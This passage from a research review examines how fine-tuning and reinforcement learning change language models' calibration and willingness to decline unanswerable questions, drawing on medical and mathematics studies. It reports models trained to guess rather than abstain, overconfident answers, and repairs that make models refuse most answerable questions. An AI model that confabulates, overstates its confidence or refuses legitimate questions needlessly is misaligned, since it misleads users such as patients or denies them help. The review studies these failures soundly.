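If narrowness caused the better calibration, a broad model would need to become narrow to match it. Lee and colleagues found a much cheaper remedy. They tested MedJev, a medical model descended from Qwen3.5-9B, which gave patients an average 31% risk of dying when 2.6% died. They then applied Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to local cases:

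new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Changing b raises or lowers all patients' risks together, and the patients stay in the same order of risk as long as a is positive. With 50 labelled patients, the ECE for death fell from 0.286 to about 0.03. Fifty patients would include only one or two deaths on average, so the correction probably reflected little more than the rarity of deaths. With 200 patients, the ECE ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across the five outcomes. Lee and colleagues also found that a correction fitted on one set of medical exam questions made calibration worse on a set of diagnostic cases, so each task needs its own labels.

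Training on several outcomes at once can also work. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b, an open general model, on 6,400 questions about later events in hospital stays, including new medicines, dialysis, test results and death. The reward was the negative of log loss, so the best strategy was to give the true probability.

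Training lowered the model's ECE on 500 held-out questions from 0.127 to 0.040. Before training, its Brier score was no better than it would have been if the model had always forecast the average rate. GPT-5's ECE was 0.042 without such training, and the difference between the two models is far too small to matter on 500 questions. Another AI model wrote and labelled the questions, and Turtel and colleagues work for the company that supplies the training software, so an independent replication would be useful.

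*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* gives a more direct comparison. Its Lang1 models were trained on five hospital tasks, including predicting readmission, either separately or together. Both versions were well calibrated on all five. Adding four tasks did not noticeably worsen calibration, as long as the model had outcomes to learn from for each task.

### Broad models that beat narrow ones

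One study found that broader models were better calibrated at forecasting time series, such as hourly sales or blood glucose. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared five models pretrained on series from many fields with ARIMA, a classical statistical method, and N-BEATS, a neural network, both fitted separately to each of six datasets.

These forecasts give values that the outcome should stay below with a given probability. For example, a hospital might forecast a number of emergency arrivals that it expects to exceed on only 10% of days. If arrivals exceed that number on 20% of days, the error is 0.10. Adler and colleagues averaged this error over nine probabilities, from 10% to 90%. The broad models' average error was close to or below 0.05 on every dataset except one about patents, where all the methods did badly. ARIMA and N-BEATS had larger errors, and their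 ranges were generally too wide on the datasets other than patents.

Adler and colleagues suggest that the broad models did well because their training loss rewards accurate levels, much as the Brier score rewards accurate probabilities. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because the models also differ in size, design and training. ARIMA was less well calibrated even on an artificial series that it could in principle have modelled perfectly, so part of its disadvantage may come from how the software fitted it or calculated its ranges.

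A larger follow-up was less favourable to broad models. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 of them on 55 dataset configurations. Their average calibration errors ranged from 0.048 to 0.147, and one model's 80% ranges contained only 40% of the outcomes. Measuring each step into the future separately raised the errors by 40% on average, because errors at different steps had partly cancelled out.

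Errors in high and low forecasts could also cancel out. When one model predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of the outcomes fell below its 10th-percentile forecast. The study found these hidden errors in broad models, but it included no methods fitted to single datasets, so it doesn't show that narrow models have fewer.

### When the population changes

A model's calibration depends on the population as well as the model. Suppose a model predicts hospital readmission from data that doesn't include whether patients live alone. Among patients with otherwise similar records, 40% of those who live alone are readmitted, compared with 20% of the others. If the two groups are equally large, a forecast of 30% for everyone is perfectly calibrated. In a town where 80% of these patients live alone, 36% will be readmitted, so the same forecast is too low. Cruz and colleagues point out that one set of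 risk scores can't in general be calibrated to different populations at once.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) uses a large benchmark to study how such changes affect classifiers, and Adler and colleagues cite it as evidence that calibration is sensitive to them. In the time-series follow-up, corrections fitted on the earliest data reduced the average error on later data by 37%. The reduction was 67% when the researchers drew the correction data at random from the whole period. A hospital that calibrates a predictor only once will probably lose some of the benefit over time.

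A model can stay well calibrated in a new population. *Risk stratification for in-hospital mortality in sepsis-associated acute kidney injury patients* tested a mortality model on an outside group of patients and found that it was well calibrated, though it slightly overestimated the highest risks. A hospital can find out whether a model is calibrated for its own patients only by comparing the forecasts with those patients' outcomes.

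Inputs outside the task altogether are harder to handle because a standard predictor has no output for flagging them. For example, if a logistic regression model adds 0.05 to the log-odds for each year of age and gives a 65-year-old patient a 30% risk, mistyping the age as 650 raises the predicted risk to almost exactly 100%. Boosted trees would treat the patient like the oldest people in the training data and return an ordinary-looking figure. *Trust Issues* (2020) found that models' uncertainty estimates do not reliably detect unfamiliar cases in tabular medical data.

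## Does fine-tuning in one field damage uncertainty reports outside it?

Fine-tuning a language model on one kind of question can make it decline to answer less often and sound surer on other kinds, including subjects and languages that the training data never covered. The form of the training examples seems a likelier main cause than their narrow subject matter. Each example has one right answer, and usually none shows the model declining. Broad instruction tuning also often raises confidence, and in the most direct experiment on declining, training on general-knowledge questions did more damage than training on medical ones.

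### Fewer refusals after question-answering training

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, started with open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that already declined to answer some questions. They fine-tuned each model on one of four sets of questions and answers. Two of the sets, MedMCQA and BioASQ, are medical and biomedical, and the other two cover general knowledge. HotpotQA's questions require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles, and Natural Questions contains questions people typed into a search engine.

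The researchers then gave the models five tests that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. FalseQA includes questions with false premises, such as "Why do penguins fly south for the winter?" NEC includes questions about things that don't exist, and RefuNQ includes ordinary search questions altered so that they have no answer. KUQ and SelfAware include questions that nobody knows the answer to.

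The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning and after a repair that Shi and colleagues designed. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused to answer with the share of its refusals that were correct. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones, in percentage points. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

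| Test | HotpotQA model: F1 | HotpotQA model: refusal gap | MedMCQA model: F1 | MedMCQA model: refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 56.5 → 68.3 | 23.3 → 17.6 | 58.5 → 69.4 | 28.6 → 25.7 |
| NEC | 35.5 → 71.9 | 13.8 → 35.8 | 45.1 → 71.0 | 20.6 → 39.7 |
| RefuNQ | 32.4 → 71.7 | 17.1 → 38.0 | 52.4 → 70.7 | 29.6 → 40.6 |
| KUQ | 68.5 → 82.9 | 50.1 → 62.0 | 67.5 → 83.0 | 48.1 → 65.2 |
| SelfAware | 67.0 → 69.4 | 51.1 → 59.8 | 62.7 → 71.0 | 45.9 → 59.9 |
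| Average | 52.0 → 72.8 | 31.1 → 42.6 | 57.2 → 73.0 | 34.6 → 46.2 |

Shi and colleagues show honesty falling substantially during fine-tuning, but they don't give the size of the loss on each test because their main results start with the fine-tuned model. The HotpotQA and medical models came from the same original, though, so the HotpotQA model's lower average F1 means that general-knowledge training did more harm than medical training.

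Prompting did not reliably undo the damage. Adding examples of suitable refusals to the prompt lowered the HotpotQA model's F1 on FalseQA from 56.5 to 16.2. A hospital that fine-tunes a model and then adds a few example refusals to its instructions could end up with fewer refusals than before.

The MedMCQA model answered only 10.3% of medical questions correctly, while guessing on a four-option exam would score about 25%. The format probably explains the low score. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, a paper from the same team, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) removed the options from MedMCQA and made the model write out the answer. Many exam questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", make little sense without their options. The score is therefore weak evidence about the model's medical knowledge. The training may also have rewarded specific answers to questions that nobody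 could answer as written, which would be an effective way to discourage the model from declining to answer. A medical model trained on complete questions might lose less of its willingness to decline.

### How the repair works

Shi and colleagues' repair returns some of the model's weights to their values before fine-tuning. It treats each row of a weight matrix as a neuron and estimates how much the neuron matters to a task from the average squared slope of the loss:

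s = average of (∂loss / ∂weights)².

A large s means that a small change to the neuron would change the loss a lot. The method calculates s on 128 examples of declining or answering appropriately, and again on 128 examples from the fine-tuning task. It then ranks neurons by

priority = s(honesty) × log(s(honesty) / s(task)).

A neuron that scores 4 for honesty and 1 for the task has a priority of about 5.5, using natural logarithms. A neuron that scores 4 for honesty and 8 for the task has a priority of −2.8, so the method leaves it unchanged. The method selects the top half of the neurons in each matrix, then keeps only those in the 40% of matrices where fine-tuning changed the selected neurons most relative to their original size. The remaining neurons contain 20% of the model's parameters.

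The restored neurons no longer match the rest of the network, which has changed. The second stage therefore adjusts their weights so that their outputs on the honesty examples stay close to the original model's. It calculates the adjustment from the curvature of the error, without further training. The whole procedure took about four minutes on one graphics processor, less than half the time of the fastest retraining method. It hardly changed accuracy on HotpotQA (from 30.7% to 30.3%) or MedMCQA.

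Most of the gain does not depend on restoring the "honesty-critical neurons" in particular. When Shi and colleagues restored randomly chosen neurons and kept the second stage, average F1 still rose to 65.4 for the HotpotQA model and 67.4 for the MedMCQA model, about two-thirds of the full gain in each case. The second stage pulls outputs towards those of the original model whichever neurons it works on.

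Shi and colleagues report that the repair recovered 33.25% of the compromised honesty. This figure is more likely a relative increase in score than the share of the loss that was recovered. The repair raised average F1 by 40% relative to its fine-tuned value in the HotpotQA model and by 28% in the MedMCQA model, a mean of about 34%. The share of the loss recovered would also depend on the scores before fine-tuning.

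### More refusals, right and wrong

F1 can rise when a model declines more questions. If half the questions are unanswerable and a model declines every question, it catches all the unanswerable ones and half of its refusals are correct, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 67%. For one comparison method, Shi and colleagues mixed some "I don't know" examples into the HotpotQA training. The resulting model had an F1 of 67.1% on FalseQA with a refusal gap of only 2.3 points, so it must have declined nearly every question.

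The same arithmetic gives approximate refusal rates for the other models. If half the questions are unanswerable, as the scores suggest for every test except SelfAware, the refusal rate r on unanswerable questions follows from F1 and the refusal gap g, both written as fractions:

r = F1 × (1 − g) / (2 × (1 − F1)).

Subtracting g gives the refusal rate on answerable questions. These are the estimates for the HotpotQA model:

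| Test | After fine-tuning: unanswerable / answerable declined | After repair: unanswerable / answerable declined | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 50% / 26% | 89% / 71% | 0.6 → 0.7 |
| NEC | 24% / 10% | 82% / 46% | 0.6 → 1.0 |
| RefuNQ | 20% / 3% | 79% / 41% | 1.1 → 1.0 |
| KUQ | 54% / 4% | 92% / 30% | 1.8 → 1.9 |

The last column is a measure from signal detection theory. It converts both rates to positions on a normal curve and subtracts one from the other. A model that declines both kinds of question equally often scores 0. Under the theory's standard assumptions, the score doesn't change if the model only becomes more willing to decline questions in general.

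On three of the four tests, the repaired model declined far more questions, both unanswerable and answerable, and told the two apart about as well as before. It clearly became more selective only on NEC. The MedMCQA model follows the same pattern, and its refusal rate on answerable RefuNQ questions rose from about 9% to 31%.

Some of the extra refusals may be appropriate, because "answerable" means only that a question has an answer, and a model with 8 billion parameters may not be able to give it. But on FalseQA the repaired HotpotQA model declined about 71% of the sensible questions, which few users would tolerate.

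### Does the model still know what it doesn't know?

Shi and colleagues argue that fine-tuned models keep their awareness of what they don't know and lose only the ability to express it. The refusal rates fit part of this claim. After fine-tuning, the model still declined unanswerable questions more often than answerable ones, and the repair mostly made it more likely to decline. But the rates can't show whether the original model was better at telling the two kinds apart.

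The researchers' own evidence comes from probes and from retraining. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The researchers trained logistic regression probes on the activations at each layer to predict whether a FalseQA question was answerable. Probes trained on the fine-tuned model had high AUROCs at every layer, and so did probes trained on the original model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning had therefore left the relevant activations arranged much as they were, whether the researchers updated all of the weights or only a small set of added ones.

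A probe may be detecting odd wording, however. Few true sentences combine words the way "Why do penguins fly south?" does, and a classifier could learn that without access to what the model knows. *Structured but Silent* (2026) shows this risk in a different task, predicting which capabilities a request calls for. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B were right on 94% of ordinary requests but only 60% of those with misleading wording. A classifier that saw only the words fell from 83% to 39%, so the probes were detecting something beyond vocabulary, but much less than the 94% suggested. A word-based classifier on FalseQA would be a useful comparison.

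Other work suggests that part of the signal is real and general. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) found that a single direction in a model's activations identified unanswerable questions in new datasets better than a trained classifier did. When the direction seemed to fail on a new dataset, the signal was still there, because adjusting the cut-off improved the results.

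Even a perfect FalseQA probe would not answer the hospital's main question. It would spot false premises, but a model may not know a drug's dose even when the question is perfectly sensible. The probes in *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) are more relevant. They were trained on trivia questions to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether its answer would be right. They also worked on other sets of factual questions but did much worse on mathematics. Running such a probe on a model before and after medical fine-tuning would test Shi and colleagues' claim more directly.

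In their retraining experiment, honesty rebounded after only 60 updates on examples of declining. They infer that the underlying awareness was intact, since a model could hardly relearn it so fast. But fast recovery on this test is weak evidence about what the model knows, because a model can quickly learn to decline almost anything. In their main results, full retraining of this kind raised the HotpotQA model's F1 on FalseQA from 56.5 to 68.6, while the refusal gap narrowed from 23.3 to 20.9 points. By the arithmetic above, the retrained model declined about 86% of the unanswerable questions and 65% of the answerable ones.

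The most defensible version of the claim is that fine-tuned models keep a usable internal signal that some questions are unanswerable, but their answers reflect it less. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for safety refusals. In both cases, the signal protects users only if the model or another system uses it.

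### Confidence that doesn't fall when accuracy does

The damage also affects a model's confidence in the answers it does give. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA, 4,452 multiple-choice questions about elementary science, and measured its token probabilities on other subjects. The last column below is the accuracy plus the ECE, which equals the average confidence if the model was overconfident throughout.

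| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (the training task) | 84.8% | 0.112 | 96% |
| Easier science questions | 84.1% | 0.135 | 98% |
| Harder science questions | 79.1% | 0.180 | 97% |
| Business | 79.2% | 0.184 | 98% |
| Culture | 79.5% | 0.176 | 97% |
| History | 77.6% | 0.192 | 97% |
| Psychology | 73.5% | 0.234 | 97% |

The model was about 97% confident whatever the subject. Its calibration was worse outside the training task because its accuracy fell there but its confidence didn't. Llama2-13B was similar, with an implied confidence of 92% to 96% on every test. These figures cover the models only after fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of the overconfidence the training caused.

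In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after tuning, across languages rather than subjects. They tuned three pretrained models on OpenHermes or Tulu 3, two large collections of instructions and responses in widely used languages. They then tested the models on translated exam questions from GlobalMMLU (42 languages) and MMLU-ProX (29 languages). The last two columns show the effect of label smoothing, a change to the training targets that penalizes complete certainty.

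| Model and test | ECE before tuning | OpenHermes | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes, smoothed | Tulu 3, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, GlobalMMLU | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| Gemma2-2B, MMLU-ProX | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.100 | 0.087 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B, GlobalMMLU | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 | 0.043 | 0.046 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-ProX | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GlobalMMLU | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
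| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-ProX | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.163 | 0.153 | 0.148 |

Gemma2-2B changed the most. After tuning on OpenHermes, it got 37% of the GlobalMMLU questions right, with an average confidence of up to about 69%. Huang and colleagues single out Yoruba, a language absent from the tuning data, in which the tuned models' confidence rose while their accuracy stayed the same.

Average ECE rose in ten of the twelve comparisons without smoothing and fell in the two that tested Mistral-7B on MMLU-ProX. Mistral-7B's accuracy on that test rose from 24% to 28% with OpenHermes and 31% with Tulu 3, evidently bringing it somewhat closer to the model's confidence. Gemma2-2B's jump in ECE from 0.051 to 0.317 is an extreme case, since most of the other increases were much smaller.

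### Is narrowness to blame, or fine-tuning itself?

OpenHermes and Tulu 3 are narrow in language but broad in task, and general chat models go through the same kind of instruction tuning. If this tuning also damages calibration in the main language of its data, narrow training can't be the whole explanation.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, using the probability each model gave to each of the four options. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points. The increase in ECE ranged from 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 32 for Gemma 3 4B, and in each of the three model families, ECE rose less in the larger model. Putting the question in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points on average. The models' developers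 produced the tuned versions, and their post-training usually includes reward-based training, so the comparison covers more than supervised fine-tuning.

Whether stated confidence also gets worse depends on how researchers ask for it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prompted each model for its confidence in each option, including the wrong ones, and found the tuned versions worse calibrated in all six pairs. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) asked only for confidence in the model's chosen answer. Across three pairs of models and three tests, expected calibration error (ECE) based on probabilities rose in all nine cases, but ECE based on stated confidence fell in six.

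The untuned models were often underconfident. On easy science questions, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B was right 82% of the time but stated an average confidence of 49%. Tuning raised its confidence to 90% without changing accuracy, and the ECE fell from 0.330 to 0.085. On MMLU, the tuned model was right 68% of the time but stated an average confidence of 92%, and its ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.237. Tuning pushed confidence towards 90% on both tests, which brought it closer to accuracy on the easy questions but made it too high on the harder MMLU questions.

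Narrow tuning doesn't always make confidence scores less useful, either. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six models separately on translation, reading comprehension and grade-school mathematics, then tested twelve ways of scoring confidence on the task each model was tuned for. Across 216 combinations of model, task and scoring method, tuning made the scores worse at ranking good answers above bad ones in 112 and better in 104. About 40% of the changes were statistically significant, split almost evenly between improvements and declines. The paper calls this calibration, but it measured ranking, so overconfidence could have grown even where ranking improved.

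A better test of narrowness would vary the breadth of the tuning data and keep the model fixed. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) came closest in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, where they tuned LLaMA-7B on equal-sized samples from two datasets. A language model generated the first, Alpaca, by expanding 175 starting tasks into 52,000 similar ones. Thousands of volunteers wrote the second, OpenAssistant, and its responses varied more in meaning. Alpaca harmed calibration more than OpenAssistant on all three tests. After one pass through OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than before tuning, though further passes reversed the gain.

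This is some evidence that variety protects calibration, but the collections also differ in author, style and quality, and both cover general topics. The training method also made a large difference. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, kept the model better calibrated than full fine-tuning did on either collection. With LoRA, even training on Alpaca improved calibration on MMLU after the first pass.

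Wang and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning on a narrow subject can do less harm than fine-tuning on a broad one. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on either HotpotQA or MedMCQA, then tested both versions on the same six sets of multiple-choice questions. The medical version was better calibrated on all six. Its ECE was 0.226 on law, against 0.288 for the HotpotQA version, and 0.165 on health, against 0.200. Together with Shi and colleagues' refusal scores, this suggests that medical subject matter itself isn't the cause of the damage. The HotpotQA training set was larger, though, with 16,000 examples against 10,000, so the difference in calibration may simply reflect more training.

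An experiment could isolate the effect of breadth much better than any of these comparisons by tuning one copy of a model on 10,000 medical questions and another on 1,000 questions from each of ten fields. Both copies would train on the same question format, with the same number of passes and the same share of unanswerable questions, and then be tested on an eleventh field.

### Why confidence rises

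Fine-tuning normally minimises log loss on the correct text. Log loss suits the hospital's readmission model, because similar patients have different outcomes. But in a typical fine-tuning set, each question appears with the same answer on every pass. If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.105. At 0.99 the loss is 0.010, and it reaches zero only at complete certainty. Once the model answers the training questions correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. That greater confidence extends to new questions, which the model answers correctly less often.

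Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one task can worsen calibration on others. They divided OpenBookQA questions into those Llama3-8B could already answer and those it couldn't, and trained it on different mixtures of the two. With familiar questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, whereas with unfamiliar questions the two rose together. Calibration generally got worse as the share of familiar questions grew, both on the training task and on other tests. Confidence also separated right from wrong answers less well after training on familiar questions, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.85.

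A strong general model already knows much of what a medical training set contains, so on this account its breadth makes later specialisation riskier. Deleting the familiar questions doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues removed 25% of them, calibration improved on one dataset and got worse on another.

Teaching a model new facts through fine-tuning, however, can lead it to confabulate, as Gekhman and colleagues found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). One plausible reason is that the model learns to give answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support, and then does so elsewhere. The two findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes. A model can have well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions, where it must pick an answer, and still invent one when it could have declined. Training data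 chosen to improve one outcome may therefore not improve the other, or may make it worse.

Training may also make a model's internal features more alike. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, use a theorem by Oh and colleagues to explain why this might matter. In simplified form,

error outside the training data ≤ error inside it + d/σ + other terms,

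where d is the number of features and σ is small when some features nearly duplicate others. With two standardised features whose correlation is 0.5, σ is 0.5 and d/σ is 4. At a correlation of 0.9, σ is 0.1 and d/σ is 20. Fine-tuning can reduce the diversity of features, according to earlier work that the paper cites, and that would raise the limit on errors outside the field.

The theorem doesn't prove that this happens in practice, because with two or more standardised features its upper limit on the error is too high to rule anything out. For such features σ can't exceed 1, so d/σ is at least d, the number of features. The error is an average squared distance between two sets of probabilities, which can never exceed 2. Loss of diversity remains a reasonable hypothesis, and the better results from varied tuning data fit it, but the direct evidence for the effect of single right answers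 is stronger.

### Correcting the overconfidence

Label smoothing with rate β sets the training target to 1 − β + β/K for the correct output and β/K for each of the others, where K is the number of possible outputs. For four options and a rate of 0.1, the targets are 0.925 and 0.025. Confidence above 0.925 in the correct output then increases the loss. In a language model, K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so the same rate gives the correct token a target close to 0.9.

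In the multilingual experiments, smoothing lowered the ECE in all twelve comparisons with ordinary tuning, and accuracy hardly fell. The tuning data needed no examples in the less common languages. But smoothing brought the ECE below its level before tuning in only four of them. Huang, Lu and Zeng found that smoothing clearly helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but helped the 3-billion version less and the 1-billion version only a little. They attribute the weaker effect in small models to the combination of a large vocabulary and small internal representations, which limits how concentrated a model's predictions can become.

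Smoothing treats every example alike, even though familiar questions seem to cause most of the overconfidence. Wang and colleagues therefore penalise high confidence only on examples the model already seems to know, as judged by a low loss on the correct answer. After training on OpenBookQA, one form of the penalty reduced the ECE on that test from 0.112 to 0.025. On history questions, another form reduced it from 0.192 to 0.063. Penalising confidence on all examples lowered accuracy, because the model still needed to learn the unfamiliar ones.

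Both methods require control over training. A hospital that buys a finished model can try a simpler remedy tested by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. They presented the model's answer as if the user had suggested it, then asked the model how likely it was to be right. On average, models were 16 to 27 points less confident in the same answer when it appeared in the user's message than when it appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. The change also lowered the average ECE by 10 to 26 points.

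Temperature scaling is riskier when the questions change. Wang and colleagues fitted a temperature to their model's written answers on MedMCQA and applied it to multiple-choice questions in other subjects. The ECE rose from 0.226 to 0.342 on law and from 0.069 to 0.586 on the harder science questions. The model got 74% of those science questions right, so overconfidence could account for an error of at most 0.26, and the correction must have made the model severely underconfident. Even on multiple-choice questions about health, a subject close to the fitting data, the ECE rose from 0.165 to 0.368. A hospital that corrects a model's confidence on one kind of medical question would need to recheck the correction for each new subject and format.

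## Does reinforcement learning on mathematics weaken abstention?

Reinforcement learning on mathematics can make a general model less likely to decline unanswerable questions, including factual questions unrelated to mathematics. This seems to happen more because the reward never favours declining than because the subject is narrow. When researchers added some unanswerable mathematics problems to the training, most models declined far more often on both mathematical and factual questions.

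Reinforcement learning on mathematics is a useful test of specialisation. Developers train a general model intensively in one field, where software can check every answer. Researchers can then compare the trained model with the original in other fields.

### Training on problems that all have answers

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on 40,007 competition problems from the DeepScaleR collection. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, its chat version Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model already specialised in mathematics. Every problem ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0. Training ran for 200 steps of 1,024 attempts, or about five passes through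 the problems.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the original problems with unanswerable ones and repeated the training. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by altering ordinary problems. For example, a problem might give the amount a runner's parents pledge per kilometre but omit the length of the race, so their total donation can't be calculated. The model earned the point on these problems only if it answered "I don't know".

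The table shows how often each model declined unanswerable questions after ordinary training and after training with the 10% mix. The factual questions come from SelfAware and include "where are all aliens located?" The last column is calculated from the published scores on five answerable tests.

| Model | Word problems declined | Factual questions declined | Altered competition problems declined | Average accuracy on answerable problems |
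|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 53% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 34% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 49% → 47% |

Before any of this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the word problems, so ordinary training removed about three-quarters of its refusals. Refusal rates fell for all four models on all three sets. But the models' average rates were low to begin with, between 0 and 20%, so the 10% mix raised three of the models well above their original rates.

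Both versions of each model trained only on mathematics, so if the narrow subject were the main cause of the loss, the version whose training included unanswerable problems should also have declined few factual questions. Only the mathematics specialist, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, improved little with the 10% mix, and it improved sharply when the share of unanswerable problems rose to 30%. It was by far the smallest model, so its weak response to the 10% mix could be due to its size as easily as its specialisation.

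One weakness of the experiment is that it counted a refusal only if the model gave the exact phrase "I don't know" in the required format. A reply that pointed out the missing number but didn't use the phrase counted as a failure to decline.

### How the reward favours guessing

If a model has probability p of solving an answerable problem, answering earns p points on average and declining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues described the same incentive to guess in right-or-wrong tests, but here it directly shapes the model's weights.

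Unanswerable problems change the calculation. Suppose the model puts the chance that a problem is unanswerable at q. Declining then earns q points on average, and answering earns (1 − q)p, so declining is better when

p < q / (1 − q).

A model that can't tell the two kinds of problem apart would have to use their shares in the training data as q. The table compares the resulting threshold with the approximate refusal rates that Song and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-7B.

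| Unanswerable share of training | Decline if the chance of solving is below | Qwen2.5-7B's average refusal rate on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | never decline | under 20% |
| 1% | 1% | under 20% |
| 10% | 11% | 80% |
| 30% | 43% | 95% |
| 50% | 100% | 95% |

When half the training problems are unanswerable, a model that couldn't tell them from answerable ones would do best by declining everything, and its accuracy would fall to zero. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on answerable problems fell only from about 55% to 45%, so it must have learned to recognise many unanswerable mathematics problems, as well as becoming more willing to decline in general.

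### Would the model also decline questions it could answer?

The 10% mix lowered each of the four models' average accuracy by 2 to 4 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems. The largest loss was 10 points, for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a 2023 competition, but that test has only 40 problems.

All five answerable tests cover mathematics, and one also includes some physics. Song and colleagues did not measure how often the models declined answerable factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 99% refusal rate on unanswerable questions is impressive only if the model still answers ordinary ones. They could have tested this with the 2,337 answerable questions in SelfAware.

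Faulty training examples may have encouraged some unnecessary refusals. When two of the researchers checked a sample of problems altered by o3-mini, about 13% did not meet the standard for being unanswerable. If some of those still had answers, the model was rewarded for declining solvable problems. However, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training a model to refuse unanswerable questions did not harm its performance on other tasks.

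### Reasoning models and the models they came from

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues compared several of these models with the ones they were trained from, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They range from biology and medicine to moral dilemmas and web searches.

| Earlier model → later model | Training added | Abstention recall (share declined) | Accuracy on answerable questions |
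|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill | Imitating written reasoning | 66% → 46% | 78% → 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1 | Imitating written reasoning | 71% → 43% | 75% → 80% |
| Tülu 3 70B, last two stages | Reinforcement learning | 67% → 66% | 79% → 79% |
| Tülu 3 8B, last two stages | Reinforcement learning | 53% → 51% | 74% → 75% |

The large drops, averaging 24 points, occurred in models trained by supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning. They show that long reasoning can come with weaker abstention, but they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The Tülu models allow that effect to be measured separately, and they lost only 1 to 2 points. Their reinforcement learning included instruction-following tasks as well as mathematics, and their earlier training included examples from one of the benchmark's sources on when not to comply, which may have limited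 the losses.

When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one set of word problems and fell on another. One question about the speed of a ladder sliding down a wall omitted the ladder's length. The model identified the omission, tried 5 and 6 metres, worked backwards from the answer options and chose one. On graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's o1 declined to answer most often at its medium reasoning setting (78%), compared with 63% at low and 60% at high.

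Reasoning training is not the only reason models fail to abstain on medical questions. On MediQ, which omits the patient's details from its questions, abstention recall was close to zero even for the leading models, most of which were not reasoning models.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern in six pairs of open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Although the prompt warned that information might be missing, the reasoning models were better at answering than at abstaining, while the ordinary chat versions were better at abstaining. Better answering can also widen this gap, so its size may overstate any loss of abstention. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) tested twelve models and reported more confabulation after large-scale reinforcement learning or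 training on long reasoning.

The reasoning models in Tsvilodub and colleagues' study needed at most about a quarter of their working to identify what was missing. The researchers then trained four models with a reward that penalised reasoning beyond that point. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the working became 44% shorter, but the training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks.

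### Rewarding a refusal that explains itself

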